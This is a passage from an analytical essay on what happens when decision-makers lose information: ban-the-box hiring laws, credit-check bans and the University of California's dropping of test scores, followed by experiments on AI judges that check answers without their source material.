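An effect of 3.9 points is large when fewer than 12% of all applications got a callback, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 2.0 points, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly zero to nearly eight. The other published versions of the estimate are 3.5 and 4.0, with similar precision. A simpler before-and-after comparison of the affected employers alone is more statistically significant, but it cannot rule out the effect of some other change over the same months. The evidence that the gap widened is reasonably good, but how much it widened remains uncertain.

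### Who gained and who lost

At affected employers that received all four applications, the callback rates were as follows.

| Applicant | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 14.1% | 14.8% |
| White, with a record | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| Black, no record | 13.4% | 10.3% |
| Black, with a record | 8.0% | 10.3% |

After the law, the rates are the same for applicants with and without a record because the employer could no longer tell them apart. The contrast is milder across all affected stores in the 2016 draft. The rate for white applicants went from 13.8% without a record and 8.8% with one to 15.0% for both. For black applicants, it went from 12.7% without a record and 8.4% with one to 11% for both.

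Employers unaffected by the laws also had a callback rate about 1.5 percentage points higher in the second period than in the first. Relative to that trend, the rate fell by about 4.6 points for black men without records and rose by about the same amount for white men with records, who gained the most at this stage. It rose by less than a point for black men with records.

### The beliefs that would explain the callbacks

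The callback rates in the table give a rough, illustrative estimate of what employers assumed when they could not see records. The estimate treats the later callback rate as an average of the two earlier rates, weighted by how likely employers thought a record was. For black applicants, the earlier rates were 13.4% without a record and 8.0% with one. The later rate of 10.3% was 3.1 points below the higher rate, which is 57% of the 5.4-point gap, so employers called back black applicants as if 57% of them had a felony conviction. White applicants did slightly better than white men without records had done before, so employers treated them as if none had a conviction.

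The implied conviction rates depend on the sample and on how the trend is handled. The milder figures for all affected stores give about 40% for black applicants and, again, none for white ones. Subtracting 1.5 points from the later rates in the table to account for the general rise in callbacks gives 85% for black applicants and 15% for white ones. In every version, employers acted as if the two groups had very different conviction rates.

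Conviction rates differ little between comparable black and white men. NELP's *Ban-the-Box “Statistical Discrimination” Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions* quotes survey figures from a June 2017 version of the paper, in which 18.5% of black men and 15.7% of white men had a criminal conviction by age 22. The gap nearly vanished after accounting for education. The 2016 draft found rates of 29.4% for black men and 24.7% for white men among those aged 18 to 25 without a college degree. The national gap in felony convictions is much wider, at 25% against 6%, but it compares black adults of all ages with everyone else. The employers in this experiment were choosing between young men with the same schooling and similar work histories.

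The formula for a missing variable gives another way to check. If employers had known the survey figures and weighted them in proportion, hiding records should have widened the racial gap by the effect of a record times the difference in conviction rates, or 5.4 × 0.028, which is about 0.15 points. Even the national felony figures would predict only 1 point. The estimate was 3.9. Agan and Starr conclude that the best interpretation is that employers rely on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates. (Autor calls this stereotyping, and reserves "statistical discrimination" for employers whose figures are right.)

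A manager with many applications and few interview slots may rank them. Even a slight suspicion can then push most black applicants below the cutoff, as happened to the plain answers when the reviewer had a quota. In that case, the 57% calculation would overstate what the manager believed.

The GED results count against that explanation. According to the 2016 draft, among young men without college degrees, 43% of those with a GED had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a diploma. A manager ranking applicants by their risk of a record should therefore have looked at the GED well before race. Yet after the laws, the penalty for having a GED at affected employers grew by only 0.2 to 1.2 points relative to other employers, which was not a statistically significant change. The draft's estimate for an employment gap was larger, around 2.5 points, but also not significant.

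Those null results are weaker evidence than they look. The standard errors for the GED are about 2 points or more. If employers had weighted the GED in proportion to the real difference, the change would have been only about 1.4 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. The overall callback rates are more informative. About four-fifths of applications went to employers who could not see a criminal record, and GED holders got callbacks 11.7% of the time, compared with 11.8% for men with diplomas. Employers who were guessing at records seem to have ignored the GED, even though it was the better clue.

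Agan and Starr (2024) later analysed the same data in *Employers' Neighborhoods and Racial Discrimination* and found that employers in neighbourhoods with few black residents accounted for the laws' entire effect on the racial gap. This suggests that the stereotype was most common among those employers. Employers were not randomly assigned to neighbourhoods, so something else about these places could be responsible, though the wider link between a neighbourhood's racial make-up and discrimination persisted after controls for many other characteristics.

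### Other explanations for the wider gap

The triple difference assumes that, without the laws, the racial gap would have changed by the same amount at employers with and without the box. Researchers usually check this assumption against several earlier periods, but Agan and Starr had only one. They argue that it is still plausible because a chain's head office normally decides whether the form has a box, while store or local managers decide whom to call. The two rounds were also only a few months apart, and they ran from winter to early summer in New Jersey but from summer to winter in New York. This timing is a good reason to doubt a seasonal explanation, but it does not replace data from more periods.

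The laws might also have changed the competition the fictitious applicants faced, if more people with convictions applied to employers who had dropped the box. But this would explain the result only if the competition hurt a black applicant more than an identical white one, and the most likely reason it would is again that employers associate black applicants with crime.

Some employers may dislike black applicants for reasons unrelated to crime, and this prejudice is harder to separate from assumptions about records. Before the laws, black men who had ticked "no" fared only 0.7 points worse than white men who had done the same. The difference should have been noticeably larger if prejudice were the main cause of the disadvantage. Knowing that an applicant had no record removed nearly all of it, which is strong evidence that employers were using race as a proxy for a record.

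The estimate may be too low, because the laws also stopped employers who had never had a box from asking about convictions in interviews. Some of these employers may have become warier of black applicants as a result, and the triple difference would subtract that effect.

### The National Employment Law Project's critique

Emsellem and Avery (2016), in *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, set out NELP's objections to the draft. Like Zatz, they blame employers rather than the law. They also challenge the finding itself, and their best argument is that the gap widened largely because white applicants with records did better. Black applicants in New Jersey did not receive fewer callbacks after the law, and across the two places both races received more. On this view, the law worked as intended but helped white applicants more.

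The published figures are partly consistent with this reading. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* reports that the overall callback rate for black applicants at affected employers was 10.7% before the laws and 10.4% after, a small drop. That average combines losses for men without records and gains for men with them, in a sample where half had convictions. Far fewer than half of real young black men have convictions, so the losses would weigh more heavily outside the experiment. Callbacks also rose at employers the laws did not affect, so the flat rate probably means that black applicants missed out on an improvement. Any estimate of how much they lost assumes that callbacks at affected employers would otherwise have followed the same trend as at the unaffected ones.

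Emsellem and Avery also point out that the effective sample is much smaller than 15,000. Many stores belong to the same chain, and if a central office screens the applications, its stores are not independent tests. They estimate that the study fully covered only about 80 firms, and the published count of chains that removed the box is only 71. Agan and Starr reply that local managers usually make the decision. Their standard errors also allow for stores in a chain behaving alike, so the wide margin of error already reflects the small number of chains, though that number is still a reason to want a replication.

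A third objection concerns New York City, where Emsellem and Avery say the study found no significant difference between white and black callback rates. They suggest that a 1977 state law against discrimination over criminal records may be the reason. But the figure they cite is the average racial gap across all employers and both periods, while the dispute is about whether the gap grew when the box disappeared. Agan and Starr found that it grew by broadly similar amounts in New Jersey and New York City, relative to each place's callback rates, though neither estimate is precise by itself.

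Another objection in the critique concerns the names. Some of those on the black list belong to black people only 70 to 80% of the time, but every applicant had two such names, which together indicate race much more reliably. Distinctively black names may also suggest poverty. Agan and Starr chose white names from families below the white median for mothers' education, which narrowed this difference but did not eliminate it. However, the same kinds of names produced almost no gap at these employers when the box was on the form. If managers began to penalise names that sounded poor only after they could no longer see records, they were still using a proxy for the record, and it still disadvantaged black applicants.

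Emsellem and Avery are right that men aged 21 and 22 are a narrow group. The experiment included no women, older workers or skilled jobs, and employers may hold different assumptions about those applicants. But it does cover the kind of jobs that people with convictions often seek.

### Delaying information and denying it

In a later post, NELP argues that employers don't need to guess whether an applicant has a criminal record, because ban-the-box laws only delay the answer. This is not a complete reply, because employers lose something by waiting.

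Autor's slides contain a simple model of why the cost of checking records matters. A firm gains 10 from hiring a minority applicant without a conviction, 2 from hiring one with a conviction, and 6 from hiring outside the minority group, where for simplicity nobody has a conviction. The firm can pay to check each minority applicant until it finds one without a record, hire from the group without checking, or hire from outside it. If 60% of the group have records, the firm expects to check 2.5 people per hire, so if each check costs 1, its expected gain is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

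Suppose a box on the form costs the firm 1 per applicant, and a later check costs either 1.2 or 2. The table shows the firm's best choice and its expected gain under two beliefs about how many of the group have records. The first is 20%, close to the survey figure for black men aged 22, and the second is 60%, close to the figure implied by the callbacks.

| Cost of learning one applicant's record | Firm that believes 20% have records | Firm that believes 60% have records |
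|---|---|---|
| 1 (box on the form) | Checks and hires from the group (8.75) | Checks and hires from the group (7.5) |
| 1.2 (short delay) | Checks and hires from the group (8.5) | Checks and hires from the group (7.0) |
| 2 (costly delay) | Hires from the group without checking (8.4) | Hires from outside the group (6.0) |

With a short delay, both firms hire the same people as before and pay slightly more to do it. With a costly delay, the firm with realistic beliefs stops checking records and gives people who have them a chance, as advocates hope. The firm with exaggerated beliefs shuts out the whole group, just as it would if it were denied the information altogether. This hurts the people without records, because the firm was never going to hire the others.

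New York City's law makes employers wait longer to ask about criminal records than New Jersey's does, but the experiment was too small for a comparison of the two to show whether a longer delay causes more substitution.

When the record check is delayed, a black man without a record who gets no callback never reaches the stage at which the check would clear him, while a man with a record who does get a callback may still lose the job when the check comes back. Employers in the study screened out nearly 90% of applicants at the callback stage. The applicants were fictitious and could not attend interviews, so the experiment could not test whether meeting a man with a record makes an employer more lenient, or measure who was eventually hired.

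Agan and Starr do not argue for repealing the laws, and they accept that lawmakers might reasonably keep them because people with records badly need help, whatever their race. They agree that enforcing the ban on racial discrimination would solve the problem, but they think enforcement is difficult because rejected applicants can almost never prove why nobody called. One of their suggestions is to remove names and home addresses from application forms, along with criminal records.

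In the 2016 draft, they also estimated how the same changes in callbacks would affect real young men without college degrees. By their calculation, the gains to black men with records would not outweigh the increase in discrimination. Callbacks would fall by 1.7 percentage points for black men overall and rise by 1.1 points for white men. Other economists dispute the net loss for black applicants.

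## Studies of laws and policies that removed information

Agan and Starr measured callbacks, while other economists have used large employment surveys to test whether ban-the-box laws changed who had a job. Their results conflict. Researchers have also studied what happened when employers lost access to credit reports and when a university system stopped looking at test scores.

### Employment after ban-the-box laws

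Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, used data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 American households. They studied men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, because employers worry most about recent prisoners, who tend to be young men with little education. They counted a man as covered by a ban-the-box law if his state, or any city or county in his metropolitan area, had one.

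Doleac and Hansen compared changes in employment in places where a law had just taken effect with changes elsewhere in the same region, and attributed the difference to the law. They adjusted for each man's age and schooling and for existing trends in his area. They estimated that the laws reduced employment among young black men without degrees by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%. They also estimated a fall of 2.3 points for Hispanic men, with weaker statistical support, and found no significant change for white men. When they compared only places that eventually adopted a law, the fall for black men was 3.1 points.

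Employment rose among some other groups, by 3.7 points for young white men where the law reached beyond government jobs and by 2.8 points for black men aged 35 to 64 without degrees. The gain among the older black men is hard to explain if employers simply disliked black workers, and easier to explain if they were using youth and race together to guess who had recently been in prison.

The losses were also smallest where employers would have found it hardest to avoid hiring young black men. In the South, where black people make up a larger share of the population, the loss was about 2% and not statistically significant, compared with 7% to 9% in the other three regions. Losses were larger when national unemployment was high and employers had more applicants to choose from. Neither pattern is conclusive, because the South also has more black-owned firms, whose managers may be less inclined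 to judge by race, and the recession of 2008 changed much besides unemployment.

A bigger difficulty is that most of these laws applied only to government jobs. By the end of 2014, only 13% of metropolitan areas had a law that covered government contractors or private firms. The figures imply that about 67% of the black men in the study would have had jobs without the laws. If the employers covered by a typical law provided a tenth of those jobs, a fall of 3.4 points would mean that the men lost about half of their jobs at those employers and found no work elsewhere.

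Doleac and Hansen reply that the campaign also influenced private employers, and that Walmart, Target and others dropped the question voluntarily. People with records may also have switched to applying for government jobs. But extending a law to private firms had no significant additional effect for black men, which is surprising if hiring managers' guesses were the cause. That comparison is imprecise because few places had laws covering private firms.

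### Corrected laws and later years

*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) reports that Doleac and Hansen recorded the dates or coverage of some laws incorrectly. Correcting these errors left the CPS estimates about the same size. But with the corrected data, the American Community Survey (ACS), which has a much larger sample, showed no significant effect on employment. The difference between the two surveys' estimates was too large to attribute to chance.

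Doleac and Hansen had expected the two surveys to disagree because the ACS changed its employment questions in 2008. When they used only the years from 2008 onwards, they found a significant fall in employment for young black men in the ACS too. This support disappeared once Burton and Wasser corrected the data on the laws. Burton and Wasser found no sign that the conflict was due to differences in who answered the surveys or in how statisticians weighted the answers. An effect as large as the one in the CPS should have been easier to detect in the ACS, so its absence there is a strong reason to doubt the original estimate.

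Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, also used the CPS but extended the period to 2019. For 2004 to 2014, they found that the laws were associated with a fall of three to four percentage points in employment among young black men without four-year degrees, similar to Doleac and Hansen's result. For 2014 to 2019, the laws were associated with a rise of two points. Over the whole period, the estimate was a fall of two points, which was not statistically significant.

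Employers had fewer applicants to choose from in the later years, which might explain the reversal. But when Kaestner and Wang separated the laws by type, they found that those covering only state employees accounted for the earlier fall. They consider that effect implausibly large and suspect it was spurious. They also found no effect of state and local government laws on young black men's employment in government jobs, where any direct effect should have been easiest to see.

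Their data have a different weakness, because employers may have ignored the laws. Kaestner and Wang cite a 2016 survey of businesses around Minneapolis and St Paul, in which 21% still asked about criminal records on their application forms. Another 23% had replaced the question with a notice that they would run a background check. Employers who still ask don't need to guess which applicants have a record. Agan and Starr, by contrast, measured the effect on employers whose forms had actually changed. A law could therefore have little effect on employment across a metropolitan area even if the employers who complied relied much more on race.

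### What an average can hide

Neither the CPS nor the ACS records convictions. Suppose that 30% of a group have records, and that a law raises their employment by 7 points while reducing everyone else's by 3. The gain and the loss each change the group's average by 2.1 points and cancel out, so neither survey would show a change. Many people without records would still have lost their jobs because of proxy substitution. Kaestner and Wang's conclusion that the laws have been neither beneficial nor harmful therefore goes further than their data support, though it may be right about the average.

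Terry-Ann Craigie (2020), in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment*, avoided this problem by using a survey that has followed the same people since 1997 and records their convictions. She found that the laws raised the probability of government employment for people with convictions by about 30%, and found no evidence of statistical discrimination against young, low-skilled minority men. Her study covers only people born in the early 1980s and relies on self-reported convictions. Because it has few people in each category, it could also miss a moderate loss among black men without records.

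Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger (2021), in *Ban-the-Box Measures Help High-Crime Neighborhoods*, instead used where people lived as a rough indication of whether they had a criminal record. They found the laws raised employment among residents of high-crime neighbourhoods by up to 4%. Doleac and Hansen object to an earlier version of the paper because it classified neighbourhoods by their crime rates in 2000, and the residents may have changed since. Neighbourhood totals also can't show which residents got the jobs. If employers turned from younger black men to older ones, total employment could rise while the younger men lost out.

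These findings do not settle whether the laws reduced black men's employment overall. The callback experiment is the best evidence that some employers substituted race for the missing record. The surveys measure employment rather than callbacks, but they are poorly suited to detecting a drop in employment confined to people without records.

### Bans on credit checks

Several American states have restricted employers' use of credit reports in hiring. Supporters argued that unpaid bills are a poor guide to job performance, and that the checks shut out people who need a job to pay their debts. They also expected the restrictions to help black applicants, who have lower credit scores on average.

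In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) found the opposite for black job-seekers. The bans reduced their job-finding rate by 3 percentage points and raised the rate of involuntary job loss among black new hires by 4 points. Bartik and Nelson attribute this mainly to how little employers learn about black applicants in other ways. They estimate that the random error in other screening tools, such as interviews, is around 60% larger for black job-seekers than for white ones.

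Removing a signal typically hurts the group for which it was most precise relative to the remaining evidence. This can happen even if that group's credit reports are worse on average.

Suppose skill follows the same bell curve among black and white applicants, with a standard deviation of 1. A credit report measures skill with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. The error in an interview has a standard deviation of 1 for white applicants and 1.6 for black applicants. A sensible employer keeps its estimate of an applicant's skill closer to the average when the measurement is noisier. It hires anyone whose estimated skill is at least 1 above the average.

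| Share of applicants hired | Credit report and interview | Interview only |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Black applicants | 9.5% | 3.0% |

The ban makes it harder for all applicants to look exceptional, with the largest effect on black applicants. Race matters here only because it affects how much the employer trusts the interview. This differs from using race to guess an applicant's credit score, although a real employer could do both.

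The result also depends on how selective the employer is. If the employer rejected only people whose estimated skill was at least 1 below the average, the ban would raise the share of black applicants hired from about 91% to 97%, because it would also make it harder for applicants to look exceptionally bad. Bartik and Nelson measured the effect across the jobs people were actually seeking, so their finding might not hold for every kind of work.

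The rise in involuntary departures supports their explanation. An employer that knows less about applicants will make more hiring mistakes and discover them later. If employers had only held black applicants to a higher standard, those they hired should not have been more likely to lose their jobs.

In *"No More Credit Score"*, Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag (2016) analysed a large collection of job advertisements and found that employers also asked for more education and experience after the bans on employer credit checks. The advertisements show this substitution directly, whereas researchers studying ban-the-box laws had to infer it from who got callbacks or jobs. Clifford and Shoag also found that employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but that black workers and people under 22 did relatively worse. Young people have had little time to gain qualifications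 or experience, so they would be expected to do worse when employers ask for more of both.

The bans still seem to have helped the people they were meant for. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Leora Friedberg, Richard Hynes and Nathaniel Pattison (2021) studied job-seekers in financial distress and found that the bans helped them into work. This is consistent with the losses that Bartik and Nelson found, since many black job-seekers are not in financial distress. Under a ban, someone with good credit and a weak interview could lose an offer to someone with bad credit and a strong interview.

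### University admissions without test scores

The University of California (UC) has nine campuses that admit undergraduates. In 2020 its governing board, the Regents, voted to stop considering the SAT and ACT, the standardised tests that most American applicants took. Students who entered in 2021 were the first the university chose without test scores. Admissions staff could still see high school grades, courses, essays and activities.

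The sharpest complaint about the results came from UC San Diego. Its *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) found that the number of first-year students whose maths was below high school level rose nearly thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025, to 921, or 11.8% of the entering class. About one student in twelve did not meet the standard for middle school, which Californian pupils normally finish at 13 or 14.

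For proxy substitution, the important question is what the people reading applications did once the scores had gone. At San Diego, two readers score each applicant from 1 to 5 on the whole application. The workgroup measured how closely these scores followed applicants' grades, ranked against others at the same high school. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the readers' scores followed grades exactly, and 0 would mean no relationship. (Weighted grades include extra credit for advanced courses.)

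| Year of entry | Correlation with weighted grades | Correlation with unweighted grades |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (scores available) | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 2021 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 2022 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 2023 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Both correlations rose in the first year without scores, as they would if readers had begun to rely on grades instead. But the workgroup gives only one earlier year, so it's unclear from the table whether the correlations were already rising. The pandemic also disrupted schools and changed who applied. According to a footnote in the report, San Diego never used test scores "in a robust manner" for admissions, though it did use them to place students in maths courses. By the omitted-variable formula, removing a signal that barely affected decisions should shift little weight to other signals.

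Any shift towards grades came when grades were becoming less informative. During the pandemic, many Californian schools replaced letter grades with pass or fail, and teachers felt obliged to mark more leniently. UC San Diego found that over a quarter of the students in its most basic maths course in 2024 had a perfect average in high school maths. Of the students whose maths was below middle school level, 94% had gone beyond the minimum maths courses UC requires, and 42% had completed precalculus or calculus.

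The correlation between students' maths grades and their placement results was only about 0.25. That figure probably understates how useful grades would be among all applicants, because it covers only students who had already got in, largely because of good grades. Rothstein (2026), in *University of California admissions and the SAT*, criticises an earlier UC analysis for the same problem, likening it to studying only professionals to judge whether height helps at basketball. Still, many students with top grades could not do middle school maths, and grades alone would not have identified them.

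### Other reasons for the decline in maths

Jesse Rothstein, an economist at UC Berkeley, thinks critics are blaming the admissions policy for a national problem. He points out that the average American 13- or 14-year-old now gets a maths score that would have been around the 35th percentile in 2013. The decline began before the pandemic and accelerated around 2020. At the University of Southern California, a private university where applicants can still choose to submit test scores, enrolment in precalculus has doubled in the last few years.

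San Diego also changed whom it admitted. California gives extra money to schools where more than three-quarters of pupils are poor, learning English or in foster care. San Diego enrolled 894 students from such schools in 2021 and about 1,800 in each of the next three years. The number of students in remedial maths, which reteaches school material, rose by 199 in 2022, and students from these schools accounted for 159 of the increase.

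This accounts for much but not all of the growth. The number of remedial students from other schools rose from 85 in 2021 to 429 in 2025. Preparation also worsened within the poorer schools. The share of their graduates at San Diego who needed remedial maths rose from one in eight in 2021 to one in three in 2025. The workgroup calculates that without this deterioration, the 2025 total would have been about 615.

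The other campuses dropped the tests at the same time as San Diego. In a survey of their maths departments, most reported that the number of students unprepared for precalculus had doubled or tripled in five years. The much steeper rise at San Diego must therefore have had some additional cause. Calling that rise thirtyfold is also misleading, because it started from only about 30 students.

Some of the increase may come from how San Diego measures preparation. When most students arrived with test scores, a good score could place them directly in a college-level course. Many more now have to take the university's placement exam, so more can do badly on it. San Diego's workgroup notes that fewer students probably took the exam before 2021, but does not estimate how much of the increase this explains.

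The workgroup's main argument is that removing the tests made it harder for UC San Diego to notice which applicants had fallen behind in maths, just when more of them had. This is possible, and the evidence from grades gives it some support, though removing the tests could not have made Californian teenagers worse at maths. But nobody has shown how many of the 921 students the university would have rejected, or admitted to a different subject, if it had seen their scores.

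Results elsewhere in the university look better. *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that average first-year grades have risen since 2021, although a university task force warned in 2020 that dropping the tests might lower them. Rothstein finds that students who entered in 2024 were more likely to return for a second year than those who entered in 2018 or 2019. But *UC students are increasingly failing introductory math courses* (Bendell, 2026) reports that the number of first-year students failing introductory maths has doubled in five years. Overall grades and retention can improve even as maths results get worse, because students can choose other subjects and professors can mark more generously.

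The University of California's *Admission Outcomes and Student Performance* (2025) adds that high school grades have become a better predictor of first-year grades since the university dropped the tests. This seems to contradict San Diego's complaint, but selection might explain it. When application readers could see test scores, they would have admitted some applicants with modest grades because of their high scores, and some of those students would have done well. Their success would have made high school grades look less predictive. Without scores, fewer such applicants would get in, so high school grades would seem to predict results better even if they had become no more informative.

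### A test that may itself be a proxy

Rothstein's more fundamental objection is that the SAT predicts success largely because it reflects family background. Students from richer families tend to score higher and to do better at university. He argues that admissions staff who would refuse to favour rich applicants openly should not favour them through a test score.

He supports this by comparing predictions made with and without information about students' backgrounds. In the 2020 task force's figures, the SAT had a weight of 0.38 in predicting first-year grades, and high school grades had a weight of 0.22. After the analysts accounted for family income, parents' education and the high school's test results, as well as campus and subject, both weights were 0.34. Rothstein describes this as a 42% fall in the SAT's predictive effect relative to that of high school grades.

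Most of that relative fall comes from the increased weight on grades. The weight on the SAT itself dropped by only about 11%, compared with 20%, 37% and 41% in the other three studies he cites. These figures support the view that the SAT is partly a proxy for background, but in every case most of its weight remained. They also suggest that grades are more informative when the person reading them knows something about the school and the family.

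John Friedman, an economist at Brown University, argued the opposing case to the Regents on 17 November 2026, saying that differences in scores reflect unequal schooling rather than bias in the test, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026). In his research, students with high grades but low scores were more likely to struggle at university. His data come from Ivy League and other elite private universities, whose applicants and teaching differ from UC's.

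At the same meeting, Rothstein said that between 2019 and 2025 the share of admitted students from under-represented minorities rose from 22% to 26% at UCLA and from 20% to 26% at Berkeley. Racial and income gaps are smaller in high school grades than in SAT scores, so a shift towards grades should help disadvantaged applicants overall. Some disadvantaged students with excellent scores and ordinary grades must have lost their best chance of admission, but Rothstein thinks that far more disadvantaged students gained.

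The timing at Berkeley suggests that a university may not need to hide a score to change its influence. The rise there began with the students who entered in 2020, a year before the university went test-free. Berkeley's admissions director had already moved test scores from near the top of the readers' form to the end, because people reading many applications quickly look first for what they expect to matter. He made other changes too, so nobody can say how much difference the new order made.

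### San Diego's replacement for the tests

UC San Diego first tried to solve its problem with the information it still had. For students entering in 2025, it used a maths-only grade average to turn down some weaker applicants to subjects that require calculus. It also raised its admission standards somewhat for applicants from the schools that receive extra state money. The university estimates that the maths cutoff kept out several hundred students. The number needing remedial maths did not fall, although a smaller share of them came from the poorer schools.

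The workgroup then proposed a "Math Index", a statistical estimate of an applicant's chance of needing remedial maths. The formula uses the applicant's grades, courses, high school, and how recently they studied maths. The workgroup insists on including the school because students with similar transcripts from different schools perform very differently on the placement exam.

This is a less crude version of the school-based algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues warned about, since it also uses grades. But an applicant who has learned more maths than most of their classmates will still get a worse prediction because of how earlier students from the school performed. A test score could correct that prediction. The workgroup's majority therefore wanted UC to reconsider standardised tests, and reported that for two decades the maths department had found the SAT maths score to be the best single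 predictor of placement.

The workgroup also recognised that some of the index's mistakes could go undetected, because if the university rejects applicants when the index predicts they will do poorly, it never learns whether they would have passed the placement exam. The report suggests admitting a small random sample without using the index and comparing how they do. San Diego's rules would allow this for up to 2% of admitted students. This would show whom the index wrongly excludes. Neither side in the dispute has been able to measure such exclusions under the test-free policy.

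### The dispute in late 2026

About 3,000 current and former UC professors signed letters in May and June 2026 calling for a return to testing; the university has roughly 26,000 faculty members, according to Zinshteyn. Palazoglu and Scott (2026), in *Academic Council Charges on Standardized Testing and the A–G Framework*, asked the faculty board responsible for admissions to report by 12 February 2027 on the advantages and disadvantages of using test scores. The Regents expect a recommendation from the faculty's Academic Senate by June 2027. The faculty board is also considering a test that Californian public schools already give to all 16- and 17-year-olds. Rothstein says this test predicts university performance as well as the SAT but produces a more diverse group of top scorers. Students applying for entry in autumn 2027 do not have to submit scores, according to the University of California's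 *Undergraduate admissions policies*.

### Who gains and who loses

When a signal disappears, the people it counted against generally gain and the people it would have cleared lose. For example, job-seekers in financial distress benefited from bans on credit checks, and Craigie found gains for people with convictions. The losers are harder to find in the data because few surveys identify people who would have got a job if the employer had known they had no criminal record.

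How withholding information affects a group as a whole depends on how its members compare with what the overseer assumes without that information. Studies of employers who added information illustrate this. Doleac and Hansen describe research by Abigail Wozniak, who found that black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers began to require drug tests, which many people had expected to hurt black applicants. Employers had apparently been assuming more drug use than the tests found. David Autor and David Scarborough studied a national firm that introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants scored lower on average. The tests did not change the racial make-up of the firm's workforce, which suggests that its managers had already assumed a difference of about that size. The people hired using the tests were more productive than those hired without them.

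The same reasoning explains why hiding test scores could help disadvantaged applicants to UC when hiding criminal records hurt many black job-seekers. An employer who cannot see a black applicant's record may assume something worse than the record would have shown. A UC reader who cannot see test scores relies on grades, and disadvantaged applicants compare better with other applicants on grades than on test scores. In both cases, the average effect on the group is a poor guide to how its members fared, because the withheld information was often the only thing that distinguished them.

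## Experiments in which an AI judge is denied evidence

An AI judge that loses its evidence will usually make more mistakes. It could be relying on a worse proxy, like the New Jersey employers who relied more on race once they could no longer see criminal records, but it could also be guessing, rejecting almost everything, or drawing on general knowledge.

### Lost accuracy and proxy substitution

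Suppose an experimenter collects answers, half of them correct and half wrong, and writes each one in a plain and a polished version, so that style is unrelated to correctness. Two AI judges check the answers against their sources. Each judge passes 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, whatever the style. The experimenter then hides the sources.

| Share of answers passed without the source | Judge A | Judge B |
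|---|---|---|
| Sound and polished | 60% | 80% |
| Sound and plain | 60% | 40% |
| Faulty and polished | 40% | 60% |
| Faulty and plain | 40% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 60% |

When denied evidence, both judges fall from 90% accuracy to 60%. Judge A only becomes less accurate, but Judge B, which used to ignore style, also starts to favour polished answers by 40 percentage points, which is proxy substitution. Researchers have mostly recorded overall accuracy, which does not distinguish between the two judges.

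### The same judge with and without its sources

Kumar and colleagues tested AI judges on seven public datasets. Each judge checked an output either without the source material ("blind") or with it ("informed"). The model, the scoring and the rest of the instructions stayed the same. The source material was a news article in one dataset, and retrieved passages, a sentence to translate or a user's instruction in others.

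In one case, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly up to $500. The researchers showed a judge the reply alone three times, and each time it found no fault. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the reply and cited the range. The reply was fluent and cautious, so the judge may have been giving credit for tone, but it would have reached the same verdict if it had ignored tone and found nothing to object to.

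The clearest results come from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Three judges, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The best judge without the document therefore did much worse than the worst judge with it. On the dataset that includes the house extension, the most capable judge without the source also did worse than a mid-tier judge with it.

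Much of the harm from withholding evidence comes from false alarms. The judge rejected 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it. On a set of news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of those that did not. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31% respectively, so the article greatly reduced false alarms but did not help this judge find errors.

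A judge that lists faults doesn't have to find a set number of them, unlike an employer with a vacancy to fill, so it can respond to missing evidence by objecting to nearly everything. This makes it less accurate, but doesn't require it to rely on a proxy.

Misses are harder to count when a judge writes its complaints in free text, because someone must decide whether a complaint refers to the error that human annotators marked. Kumar and colleagues mainly used a small language model to decide this. By its count, the judge found 366 of 562 errors (65%) without the source and 514 (91%) with it. By a stricter method, which looked for overlap with the text the judge quoted, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it. The stricter method overstates the performance of a judge that quotes almost everything, but the disagreement is still a good reason to give more weight to results that need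 no matching, such as those for the 1,100 labelled claims.

Giving the judge the source did not always help. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. For translations from English into German and Russian, adding the English sentence lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 to 11 percentage points, perhaps because it drew the judge's attention to meaning and away from faults visible in the translation itself.

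The researchers also gave a blind judge a tool for spotting contradictions within an answer. Internal consistency is a proxy an overseer might fall back on when it can't check the facts. The judge raised fewer false alarms with the tool, but the share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30% because most wrong answers were internally consistent. Since the researchers imposed this proxy, the test shows the effect of relying on it, but not that judges adopt it unprompted.

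### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge can do nearly as well with a small part of the source as with all of it. For 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues picked out the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the text in total. With only those sentences, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge received only the rest of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

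This is useful to anyone who withholds material for reasons of privacy or cost, since disclosing the right tenth may preserve most of a judge's accuracy. But whoever selects that tenth needs access to the whole source. The wrong material can be worse than none. When the researchers substituted a source from a different item, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. (These come from a different set of answers and conditions, so they are not comparable with the 3.36.)

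### When the judge relies on its own beliefs

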